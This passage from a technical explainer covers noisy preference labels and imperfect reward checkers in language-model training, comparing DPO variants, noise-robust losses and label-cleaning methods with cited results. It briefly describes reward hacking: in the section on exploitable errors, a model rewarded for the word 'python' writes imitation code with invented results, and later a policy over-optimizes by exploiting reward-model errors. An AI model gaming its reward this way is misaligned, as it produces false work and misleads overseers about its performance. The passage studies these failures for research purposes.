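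Normalization does not cancel a checker's mistakes, because the rewards are still 0 or 1. The mistakes reduce the average gap between correct and wrong answers without reducing the spread of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues show that they multiply the size of a GRPO update by

(1 − a − b) × (standard deviation without errors) / (standard deviation with errors)

If both error rates are 0.2, then on a problem that the policy solves half the time, the standard deviation stays at 0.5 and the update shrinks to 60% of its error-free size. On a problem that it solves 90% of the time, the errors raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.44, and the update shrinks to 41%. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its updates shrink to 60% on both problems. The choice of normalization may matter little in short runs. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier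 Costs* (2026), several normalization methods gave similar results after 80 steps with a 1-billion-parameter model.

The damage also depends on whether errors affect a whole group of answers at once. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results for every answer in a group. This exactly reverses the group's update, so if it happens with probability p, the average update is 1 − 2p times the clean one. The model's score stayed within one point of the clean result at reversal rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but fell substantially at 40% and above. Reversing each answer's results separately did more damage, because it scrambles the ranking within a group. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group reversals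 and 0.900 for clean training, though the 0.864 figure is based on only two runs.

### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

Random errors are the mildest case. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a dataset behind earlier claims that models could learn from entirely wrong reference answers, and found that at least 16% of those answers were correct. When they removed these and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest, it scored 9 points lower on a standard mathematics test than a model trained on clean data, and no better than one rewarded only for formatting its answers properly. The wrong references came from the model's own attempts, so the checker rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. Human errors also did damage. On a task of translating questions into database queries, models trained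 on the original data, which contained such errors, were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on a corrected version.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted specific faults in a checker for decimal arithmetic. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a particular format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid that format. Accepting any answer that contained a chosen word was more harmful. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but accuracy levelled off at 64%. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% for a perfect checker.

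Such a collapse can occur even if the checker initially accepts very few wrong answers, because training makes the rewarded mistake more common. Measuring the factor 1 − a − b before training would therefore not reveal the danger. An AI judge that favours long answers creates a similar risk, since a policy can easily learn to write longer answers.

### When a weaker reward is better

Restoring the full margin is not always desirable. In the earlier example, 80% of people lean towards A and 20% towards B, which gives a fitted margin of 0.57. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 1, the policy trained on that margin gives A 64% of the time, which matches A's share of the labels. Raising the margin to 1, the majority's own margin, would increase A's share to 73% and under-represent the minority. But a weaker reward keeps the minority represented only if β is large enough.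 With β at 0.1, the policy gives A 99.7% of the time even with a margin of 0.57.

A weaker reward may also limit over-optimization, in which a policy keeps raising its score by exploiting the reward model's errors while its answers stop improving or get worse. When Razin and colleagues continued training for long enough, the true reward levelled off sooner for policies trained on learned reward models than for those trained on the true reward. A smaller margin keeps the policy closer to its starting model, where scores are more likely to be reliable. This may partly explain why Anthropic got better results when it clamped its AI labels to between 40% and 60%.

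However, contradictory labels are a poor way to get this restraint. They weaken the preferences that developers want but can leave a consistent bias towards long answers intact, so the policy has relatively more to gain from length. The amount of restraint also depends on how often labellers happened to disagree, and group normalization can remove it. A developer who wants a more cautious policy can instead raise β by a chosen amount.

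## Can a noise-robust loss restore the lost strength?

Lowering β cannot restore every margin, because flipped labels shrink large margins more than small ones. A noise-robust loss instead changes what the model learns from each label. Some of these losses can, in theory, recover the original margin, but the simplest one weakens the preference further.

Most noise-robust losses start from the logistic loss, L(m) = −log σ(m), where m is the margin in favour of the chosen answer. Reversing the label changes the loss to L(−m), which equals L(m) + m.

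### Label smoothing weakens the preference again

Label smoothing treats every label as probably right instead of certainly right. Given an assumed flip rate ε, it mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for its reverse:

(1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m) = L(m) + εm

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, applied label smoothing to DPO in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO). The extra term in the loss, εm, penalizes the model in proportion to m, the margin it gives the chosen answer. Even if all the labels agree, the margin stops growing at log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 when ε is 0.2. This limit is useful when a network might otherwise memorize individual labels and give them very large margins. When Anthropic clamped some of its AI labels to between 40% and 60% in 2022, it set the same limit as smoothing with an ε of 0.4.

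However, flips have already multiplied the lead in the observed labels by 1 − 2ε, and smoothing multiplies it by the same factor again. With an ε of 0.2, a true margin of 1 corresponds to a lead of 46 percentage points, which flips reduce to 28 and smoothing then reduces to 17. The margin falls to 0.57 and then to 0.34, while a true margin of 3 falls to 1.22 and then to 0.68.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) reach a related result by a different method in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. They modify DPO to account for the possibility that the true preference rates differ from the recorded ones, and show that this is equivalent to penalizing overconfidence where the preference signal is weak. The penalty can limit the harm from a misleading label, but it does so by keeping margins smaller.

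### Subtracting the expected effect of flips

Chowdhury and colleagues reverse the sign of the second term. Their loss, called robust DPO or rDPO, is

[(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε) = L(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this loss equals the one that clean labels would have given. To see why, let m be the margin in favour of the answer that the labeller really chose. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct, and the loss is the expression above. With probability ε the label is reversed, so L(m) and L(−m) swap places. The average is therefore

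[((1 − ε)² − ε²) L(m) + (ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)) L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

The second bracket is zero, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, which leaves L(m). Since this holds for every m, minimizing rDPO on enough flipped labels gives the same margin as minimizing the ordinary loss on clean ones. In the running example, the fitted margin rises from 0.57 back to 1. The correction removes only the effect of the flips, so the 27% of labellers who honestly prefer B still influence the margin.

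Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the same formula works for reward models and for other losses. For IPO, which pulls each implicit margin towards 0.5, the formula raises the target to 0.5/(1 − 2ε), or 0.83 when ε is 0.2. Flipped labels pull the margin towards −0.83, so the average target across all labels is 0.5 again.

### Building the flip into the prediction

Another option is to leave the loss alone and have the model predict the observed preference rate, flips included. The loss becomes

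−log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m))

This loss is lowest when the predicted rate matches the observed rate. With 64% of labels favouring A and an ε of 0.2, the two rates match at a margin of 1.

Chowdhury and colleagues correctly call this loss biased, because its average value differs from that of the clean loss. But its minimum is still in the right place, and the minimum determines the margin. They also show that label smoothing is an upper bound on this loss. A developer who minimizes the upper bound instead gets a margin of 0.34 and loses the strength that the likelihood would have recovered.

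### Losses that protect only the ranking

Both corrections need a value for ε. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid this with a family of losses in which the loss for a label and the loss for its reverse always add up to a constant:

ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K

One example is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(m) = σ(−m), for which K is 1. When a share ε of the labels flips, the average loss becomes

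(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) + εK

Flips therefore rescale the loss and add a constant, neither of which moves its minimum. Nishimori and colleagues call the resulting method symmetric preference optimization, or SymPO.

The disadvantage is that honest dissent doesn't affect the minimum either. Under the sigmoid loss, a label for A and a label for B have gradients of equal size and opposite sign at every margin, so the majority always determines which way the margin moves. The margin keeps growing until training stops, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer A.

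Nishimori and colleagues prove that common symmetric losses still rank answers correctly, given enough data covering every pair. They also prove that a correct ranking is enough for the trained policy to earn a higher average true reward than the starting model, but they don't guarantee how much higher. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the ranking, while a policy trained with a fixed β also depends on the size of the margins.

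They also consider flip rates that differ between the two possible labels. For instance, an annotator might favour GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. They replace the two rates with a single average by swapping answers at random. But if a model can recognize GPT-4's style, it can learn the annotator's bias, and an average rate no longer describes the problem.

### How hard each label pushes

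The differences are easiest to see in a single training step. Suppose the model has reached the true margin of 1 in favour of A, the flip rate is 0.2, and 64% of the labels favour A. The table gives the force of each label on the margin, the net force of all the labels, and the margin at which that net force would be zero.

| Loss | Label for A | Label for B | Net force on the margin | Final margin |
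|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.09 | 0.57 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.15 | 0.34 |
| rDPO | 0.60 | 1.06 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Flip in the likelihood | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.20 | 0.20 | +0.05 | No limit |

Compared with DPO, conservative DPO subtracts ε from the gradient weight of every label, and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which is one third here. As Chowdhury and colleagues note, rDPO therefore also moves the model faster in the wrong direction when a label is flipped. It does better only on average, because most labels are correct.

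The likelihood correction and rDPO reach the same margin when there is a lot of data on each kind of pair. With less data, rDPO is much more sensitive to individual labels. Suppose the model gives A a margin of 5 over B, and the next label is for B. The gradient that reduces the margin is 0.99 under DPO and 1.33 under rDPO, but only 0.02 under the likelihood correction, because at that margin the label is much more likely to be flipped than correct.

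Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, argue that a truly robust objective should produce identical model parameters even under severe label noise. They prove that no alignment method existing at the time met this stricter standard, and propose one that does, Hölder-DPO. Their result does not contradict the proof for rDPO, which shows that the loss is right on average if the developer knows ε.

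### What happens when the assumed flip rate is wrong

Developers rarely know the flip rate ε. Both rDPO and the likelihood correction in effect divide the observed lead by 1 − 2ε, so a wrong value of ε gives a wrong margin. The next table shows the margins both methods recover when the true flip rate is 0.2.

| Assumed flip rate | Recovered margin when m = 1 | Recovered margin when m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
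| 0 | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | No limit |

Guessing the noise rate too low leaves some of the weakening in place. Guessing it too high is more dangerous, because strong preferences can grow without limit. For example, with a true margin of 3, the observed lead is 54 points, and dividing it by 0.5 gives 109. No finite margin produces a lead above 100 points, so training keeps raising the margin.

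Labels on a single kind of pair cannot show whether disagreement comes from a small margin or from flipped labels. A 64% share for A is equally consistent with a margin of 1 and a flip rate of 0.2, or a margin of 0.57 and no flips. Pairs with an obvious answer are more informative, since almost all the disagreement on them must come from flips. A developer could include some of these pairs to measure the flip rate ε, provided that labellers make mistakes on easy and hard pairs at the same rate.

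Chowdhury and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations, where the real flip rate is unknown, and got the best held-out accuracy with 0.1. However, accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so it is a poor guide to which ε restores the margins to the right size.

The correction does the most harm when it treats disagreement as error. If the margin is 1 and nobody makes a mistake, 27% of labels still favour B. A developer who takes those labels to be flips will correct a 73% majority into a unanimous one, and the margin will grow without limit. The correction can also remove the preferences of a minority with different values. When 80% of people favour A by a margin of 1 and 20% favour B by the same margin, a correction with an ε of 0.2 recovers exactly the majority's margin, because it treats the other 20% as having clicked on the wrong answer.

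### Noise and memorization

Even with the right ε, the corrected loss becomes very noisy as ε approaches one half. On a pair with margin m, flips give the rDPO loss a variance of

ε(1 − ε)m² / (1 − 2ε)²

At a margin of 1, the standard deviation of the robust loss is 0.67 when ε is 0.2 and 2.4 when ε is 0.4, while the clean loss it estimates is 0.31. Chowdhury and colleagues observe that the variance stays bounded without the division by 1 − 2ε, and that omitting the division doesn't change the best policy. But omitting it also shrinks the average loss by the same factor, so the noise is just as large relative to the signal. Their bound on the error in the policy's parameters grows as 1/(1 − 2ε) with or without the division.

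The rDPO loss on a single label also has no lower bound. With an ε of 0.2 it is L(m) − m/3, which keeps falling as the margin m grows. Under DPO, the force of a label fades towards zero as the margin grows, but under rDPO it never drops below one third. Opposing labels normally balance this force, as they do in the first table. A network that memorizes each pair separately has no opposing labels, so rDPO drives every margin up indefinitely, including those that favour the wrong answer.

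Conservative DPO is safer in this situation because its margins stop growing at 1.39. The corrected form of IPO also has a finite optimum for every label. A developer who uses rDPO to train a large network with one label per pair therefore needs another way to limit the margins, such as making a single pass over the data.

### Results with random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO under favourable conditions. A GPT-2 model continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, with higher scores for more positive reviews. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average rewards were:

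| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC (hinge loss) | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

They also trained separate reward models on the flipped labels and then trained policies against them. The average reward was 0.78 with the ordinary logistic loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction. Label smoothing therefore improved on the uncorrected loss in a reward model, although it had done worse than no correction in DPO.

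rDPO closely matches clean training, but this doesn't show that it restored the margins. The classifier's score is close to its maximum of 1, so a policy with the right preference but a margin half or twice the correct size could also score 0.99. The clean labels also always favoured the higher-scoring review, with no Bradley-Terry variation, so they define no finite margin to restore.

The gains were smaller with the original HH-RLHF labels and an assumed flip rate of 0.1. For Llama 2 7B, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

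Later comparisons are less favourable. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward models on three preference datasets, using several losses and their own method, collaborative reward modelling. The table shows average accuracy over five tests, some on held-out pairs from the training dataset and others on RewardBench.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% random flips | 40% random flips |
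|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 72.4% | 67.8% | 63.4% |
| Label smoothing | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| rDPO correction | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Collaborative reward modelling | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

Averaged across datasets, smoothing and the rDPO correction each added about two points at a flip rate of 20%, but both did worse than the ordinary loss at 40%. At 40%, the rDPO correction still gained 1.4 points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs but lost 3.6 on HH-RLHF, whose original labels are probably noisier. The corrected loss has high variance when the flip rate is near one half, which would explain a result like this.

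When the researchers used the same losses to train policies directly, with 40% of the preference labels flipped, rDPO's win rate on helpfulness prompts was 75%, compared with 70% for DPO. On harmlessness prompts, rDPO won 59% of the time and DPO won 61%. On summaries, both won 29% of the time. Conservative DPO did worse than DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and slightly better on summaries.

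*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also reports that conservative DPO's accuracy fell from 63.5% with clean labels to 55.3% at 40% noise. The paper's own method, Dr. DPO, adds protection against unfavourable shifts in the data, but its accuracy also fell, from 66.2% to 58.8%. At 40% noise, it still beat DPO, IPO, conservative DPO and rDPO. Its lead over conservative DPO grew only from 2.7 points with clean labels to 3.5 points at 40% noise, so most of that lead did not depend on the added label flips.

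None of these experiments compares the recovered margins with the true ones. Accuracy and win rates can improve because the model gets more signs right, because it memorizes fewer errors, or because it regains lost strength. The argument that a corrected loss restores strength therefore depends mainly on the mathematics, which assumes random flips at a known rate.

### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

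Real errors are unlikely to affect every pair equally, and if they follow a pattern, correcting with a single ε can strengthen that pattern. At an assumed flip rate of 0.4, rDPO multiplies the lead of every pattern in the labels by five. If labellers often prefer the longer answer by mistake, rDPO amplifies that mistake along with the real preferences.

*When Human Preferences Flip* deals with this by giving each pair its own flip probability. Its method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), uses the likelihood correction from above but replaces ε with the output of a small logistic model. That model's inputs are the two answers' average length, average log-probability under the policy and average implicit reward, plus the absolute difference between the answers on each measure. None of these inputs depends on which answer the label favours, so the flip model can only learn which pairs tend to have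 unreliable labels, not simply to prefer longer answers.

After a warm-up period for the flip model, training alternates between the flip model and the policy. If a pair's estimated flip probability is below one half, its label counts for less. At one half the label has no effect, and above one half the update changes direction, so FA-DPO in effect reverses the label.

To test the method, the researchers added flips to two datasets using a randomly initialized logistic model of the same general kind. They adjusted it so that a chosen share of pairs scored above 0.8, and flipped all of those. In these tests, FA-DPO's own flip model could use only the lengths. The results for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, measured as accuracy on clean test pairs, were:

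| Method | UltraFeedback, 0% | 20% | 40% | HH_Golden, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 98.9% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 82.5% | 60.9% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 96.8% | 87.8% | 56.8% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

With 20% of the labels flipped, rDPO beat DPO on both datasets even though the flips were not random. At 40%, it did worse than DPO on both and fell below chance on UltraFeedback, as expected if it amplified the pattern in the errors. FA-DPO barely lost any accuracy. It was also the most accurate method with larger models. At 40% on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B scored 78.9% with FA-DPO, 65.7% with conservative DPO and 65.0% with DPO.

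However, the test strongly favors FA-DPO, because the flips were generated with a logistic function of a few features and FA-DPO detects them with a logistic function of some of the same features. Errors made by a tired or careless annotator would be much less predictable. The warm-up also matters a great deal. With 20% of HH_Golden labels flipped, accuracy was between 77% and 85% without the warm-up and at least 96.8% with it.

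The theoretical guarantees have a similar weakness. One theorem shows that the policy learns the right preferences if the flip model is accurate. Another shows that the flip model converges quickly to the right answer if the policy is already accurate. Neither shows that both will converge to the right answer if both start out wrong. Training could converge on a different explanation of the same labels, such as one that treats a real preference for short answers as a tendency to make mistakes when the answers differ in length.

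On UltraFeedback, the methods differed less in win rate than in accuracy. Conservative DPO beat the starting model 66 to 68% of the time at every flip rate, never more than about three points behind FA-DPO. Even DPO won 64% of the time at a flip rate of 40%, where its accuracy was close to chance. On HH_Golden the differences were large. At a flip rate of 40%, win rates were 79% for FA-DPO, 54% for rDPO, 49% for conservative DPO and 27% for DPO.

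### Letting the model choose which labels to trust

Collaborative reward modelling trains two reward models side by side instead of estimating flip probabilities. For each batch, each model picks the pairs whose labels agree best with its own scores, and the other model trains on that selection. Each model keeps a share of pairs equal to 1 minus the estimated noise rate. Using two models reduces the risk that a model will keep confirming its own errors, and in the researchers' tests a single model that reviewed itself did worse. Training also moves from pairs with large margins to pairs with small ones, so that the two models develop at a similar pace.

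In the earlier table, the noise-robust loss beat the ordinary loss by 4.4 points with no added flips, 6.4 points with 20% and 4.8 points with 40%. Part of the gain on the unmodified data may come from removing errors already in it. But if flips explained the whole lead, it should have been clearly largest at 40%.

This kind of selection can also overshoot the true margin. For example, 100 labels on pairs with a margin of 1 and a flip rate of 0.2 would split into about 64 for A and 36 for B. A model that discards the 20 labels it assigns the lowest probability will discard 20 of the 36 for B. The remaining 64 and 16 give a margin of about 1.4. Only about 15 of the 36 labels for B were flips. The other 21 came from people who preferred B, and the model cannot distinguish them from the flips.

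Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets of items with the smallest total mismatch. Here the two sets are the recorded scores and the reward model's predictions. The mismatch between a score and a prediction is small if their answers have similar meanings and the two values agree. The method can leave a fixed share of the data unmatched, so it can exclude recorded scores that conflict with the predictions for similar answers. The best share to leave out was roughly the noise rate, so this method also needs an estimate of that rate.

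They flipped labels in three datasets and trained small networks on text representations from an existing reward model. Compared with ordinary training, the average squared error fell from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The matching alone, with no data left out, lowered the error to 0.067 on HelpSteer but only to 0.116 on UltraFeedback, so leaving data out made more of a difference on UltraFeedback. Policies trained against the resulting reward models also scored somewhat higher on three safety tests. Qwen2.5 7B's HarmBench score, for example, rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

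These figures can't be compared with those for FA-DPO or collaborative reward modelling. Pan and colleagues predict a score for one answer at a time, so their training objective has no reward margin between two answers, and they don't compare their method with conservative DPO or rDPO. They also acknowledge that their method assumes errors are less consistent than correct labels. If annotators regularly favour long answers, their errors will be consistent, and the method will have no basis for excluding them.

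Other methods use the policy's own implicit reward margin to judge each label during training. *CompassDPO* (2026), first released as wDPO, uses it to stop unreliable comparisons from distorting the update for a whole batch. *PLC-DPO*, by Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), uses it to treat each pair as clean, flipped or tied. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO averaged a 60.5% win rate against DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next best method. The tied category is useful because a near-tie calls for a smaller margin, while a flip calls for a larger one in the other direction. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) instead learns a function that sets the weight of each sample. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, by Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), addresses an attacker who flips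 selected labels, and removes or reduces the weight of the pairs whose reversal would affect training most.

Luo and colleagues give each comparison its own reliability weight in the likelihood and learn the weights together with the policy. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a weight of 0 treats the label as reversed. A penalty on low weights makes the method less likely to discount every label that the policy fits poorly. With 10 to 30% of labels flipped, the win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on clean labels. A method that only restored lost strength could match clean training but not beat it. The extra gain might come from correcting errors in the supposedly clean labels, or from suppressing honest dissent and so exaggerating the majority's preference.

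They also prove that, with one label per comparison, no such method can identify every flip among n comparisons unless the margins are at least on the order of log n. This is because people sometimes choose the lower-scoring answer without any error, and such a choice looks exactly like a flip. When the margin m is large, the probability of this is roughly e^(−m). Among 10,000 comparisons, the probability has to be around one in 10,000 for such choices to be rare enough to ignore, which requires a margin of about 9. With a margin of 3, about 470 of the 10,000 labels would be such choices.

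## Can flipped labels be found and corrected?

Data cleaning looks for individual flipped labels before training and removes or reverses those it finds, whereas a noise-robust loss can be right on average without identifying any. Since a flipped label can look exactly like an annotator's honest disagreement, the developer can only estimate how likely each label is to be wrong.

### The probability that a label is wrong

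Suppose a model gives A a 90% chance of being preferred, the recorded label says B, and the developer believes that 20% of labels are flipped. There are two ways to get a label for B. Either the correct label was A and it flipped, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or the correct label was B and it did not flip, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that the label is wrong is therefore

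0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69%

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayes' rule during training to estimate the chance that each label is wrong. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed flip rate, ε. If the model is 90% confident in the other answer, the label has a 50% chance of being wrong at a flip rate of 10%, and a 32% chance at 5%. In general, a label is more likely wrong than right only if the model's confidence in the other answer exceeds 1 − ε.

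Removing or reversing every label that is probably wrong would leave only labels for A in this case, which would overshoot the true margin. Cao and colleagues avoid this by counting each label for B as 31% for B and 69% for A in the loss.

The calculation also marks sincere minority preferences as probable errors. Suppose that 90 of 100 people want A, 10 want B, and nobody misclicks. A well-trained model gives A a 90% chance. If the developer still assumes a flip rate of 20%, perhaps because labels on other pairs are unreliable, the formula again gives each of the ten labels for B a 69% chance of being wrong, although none of them is. A more accurate model would not help, because the formula does not include the reason somebody chose B.

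### Reward models and AI judges as detectors

To predict which answer in each pair is better, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the suspect data itself, Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations. Each model saw the data in a different order. For each pair, they averaged the ten margins in favour of the chosen answer to get a reward gap. A negative gap means that the models score the rejected answer higher on average, despite having been trained on the opposite label.

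About 25% of the pairs had a negative gap. In one, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen answer was "That's a tough one", and the rejected answer was a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap for this pair was −5.86, and the label is almost certainly a mistake. In another pair, both answers asked what kind of running programme the user wanted, and the gap was 0.003.

As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a held-out set of pairs, which they sorted by reward gap into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 96% of pairs in the highest group, 54% in the group nearest zero and 16% in the lowest. If GPT-4 was right, reversing every label in the lowest group would have corrected 84% of them and made the other 16% wrong.

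The method assumes that the reward models have not memorized their training data, since a model that had fitted every flipped label would show a positive gap for all of them. Averaging ten models reduces the effect of chance differences between training runs, but it doesn't correct an error that all ten learned from the same labels.

Outside reward models avoid some of this circularity. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) used a committee of six public reward models, each of which voted against a label if it scored the rejected answer higher. They tried a unanimous rule, which flagged a label if all six models voted against it, and a majority rule, which required at least four votes. If each model were right on 80% of pairs, independently of the others, the majority rule would catch 90% of flipped labels and wrongly flag 1.7% of correct ones. The unanimous rule would almost never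 flag a correct label, but it would catch only 26% of flipped ones. Real reward models share training data and biases, so they make the same mistakes more often than independent models would.

An AI judge can also find flipped labels. Yeh and Li had GPT-4o score both answers from 1 to 10, shown in random order, and flagged the label if the rejected answer scored higher. This cost about $350 for the 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF. Even with the random order, position bias can lead the judge to flag correct labels.

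### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

When several annotators label each pair, comparing their labels can also help find errors. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the correct labels and each annotator's error rate together. It starts with a guess at the correct labels, such as the majority's choice. It then measures how often each annotator matches those labels, uses the results to re-estimate the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

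Reliable annotators count for more, so they can outvote a majority. Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time chooses A, while two who are right 60% of the time choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4

so A has an 80% chance of being correct, even though it lost the vote two to one.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) applies this idea to preference labels in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO estimates how often each annotator chooses A, B or a tie for each possible correct label. It drops pairs whose most likely label is a tie. During DPO, it then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree, although an evenly split pair still gets a little over half the weight of a unanimous one.

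With Llama 3 8B trained on MultiPref, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 43.7% to 46.6%. With Qwen2.5 7B, the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of the gain for Llama came from re-estimating the labels. When Huang and colleagues kept the weighting but treated all annotators equally, the results were about the same as for ordinary DPO.

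Re-estimating the labels raised the share of pairs discarded as ties from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. The method therefore improves the data partly by discarding many disputed pairs, as well as by correcting labels. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as if it were one person. The method still helped in most tests there, which makes it less certain that the gains depend on knowing which annotators are reliable.

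Cao and colleagues also estimate annotators' reliability, but they compare each label with the policy's own prediction. An annotator's reliability is the average probability that their labels are correct. When they added known amounts of noise to copies of a dataset, the estimates followed the true reliability closely. They warn, however, that the method could favor incorrect labels if the starting model is badly misaligned.

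A consistent minority fares even worse under this kind of model than in the earlier calculation. Huang and colleagues write that their estimated preference "is not intended to force a single objectively correct answer", but the arithmetic depends on each pair having one true label. If one person nearly always prefers the brief answer when everyone else prefers the detailed one, the method could estimate that person's accuracy on such pairs at only 10%. Their next vote for a brief answer would then multiply the odds that the detailed answer is correct by nine, so a sincere preference would be treated as strong evidence for its opposite.

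### What happens after removal or reversal

Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. For each version of the data, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen answers and then trained it with DPO. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the final answers. The table gives the average scores, which can be compared only within a column.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
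|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| AI judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| AI judge, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
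| Majority vote, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Keep varied prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Difficulty of chosen answer, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Difficulty gap, reverse | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

The difficulty methods measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the answer. The gap version compares this measure for the chosen and rejected answers.

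Removing the labels that a majority of the committee rejected was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it raised the score from 6.32 to 8.48, while reversing the same labels lowered it to 3.18. Five of the detection methods have both a removal and a reversal version, and removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons across the datasets. Reversal clearly beat no cleaning only twice, both times on HH-RLHF.

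Majority-vote removal also raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm. With five base models, it helped every time on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of the ten cases on the other two datasets.

### Why removal is usually safer

If a flagged label has probability w of being wrong, keeping it adds 1 − 2w to the right answer's lead on average, removing it adds nothing, and reversing it adds 2w − 1. When w is 0.69, reversal adds 0.38 and is the best choice. But if the detector is overconfident and w is really 0.31, reversal subtracts 0.38, whereas removal only loses some data.

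By this arithmetic, however, removing the flagged pairs should never beat both reversing their labels and keeping them. Reversing should help more if most of the labels are wrong, and keeping them should help more if most are right. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removal beat both by a wide margin, so flipped labels were probably not the only problem with those pairs.

Yeh and Li found a likely reason when they read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product information. The answers were often generic or invented, so the model would have learned little from either label. Some of the flagged labels were already correct. If both answers are harmful, as can happen in a safety dataset, training on either label makes one of them more likely. Reversal caused another problem in this experiment, because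 the model first learned to imitate the chosen answers, which now included some that annotators had rejected.
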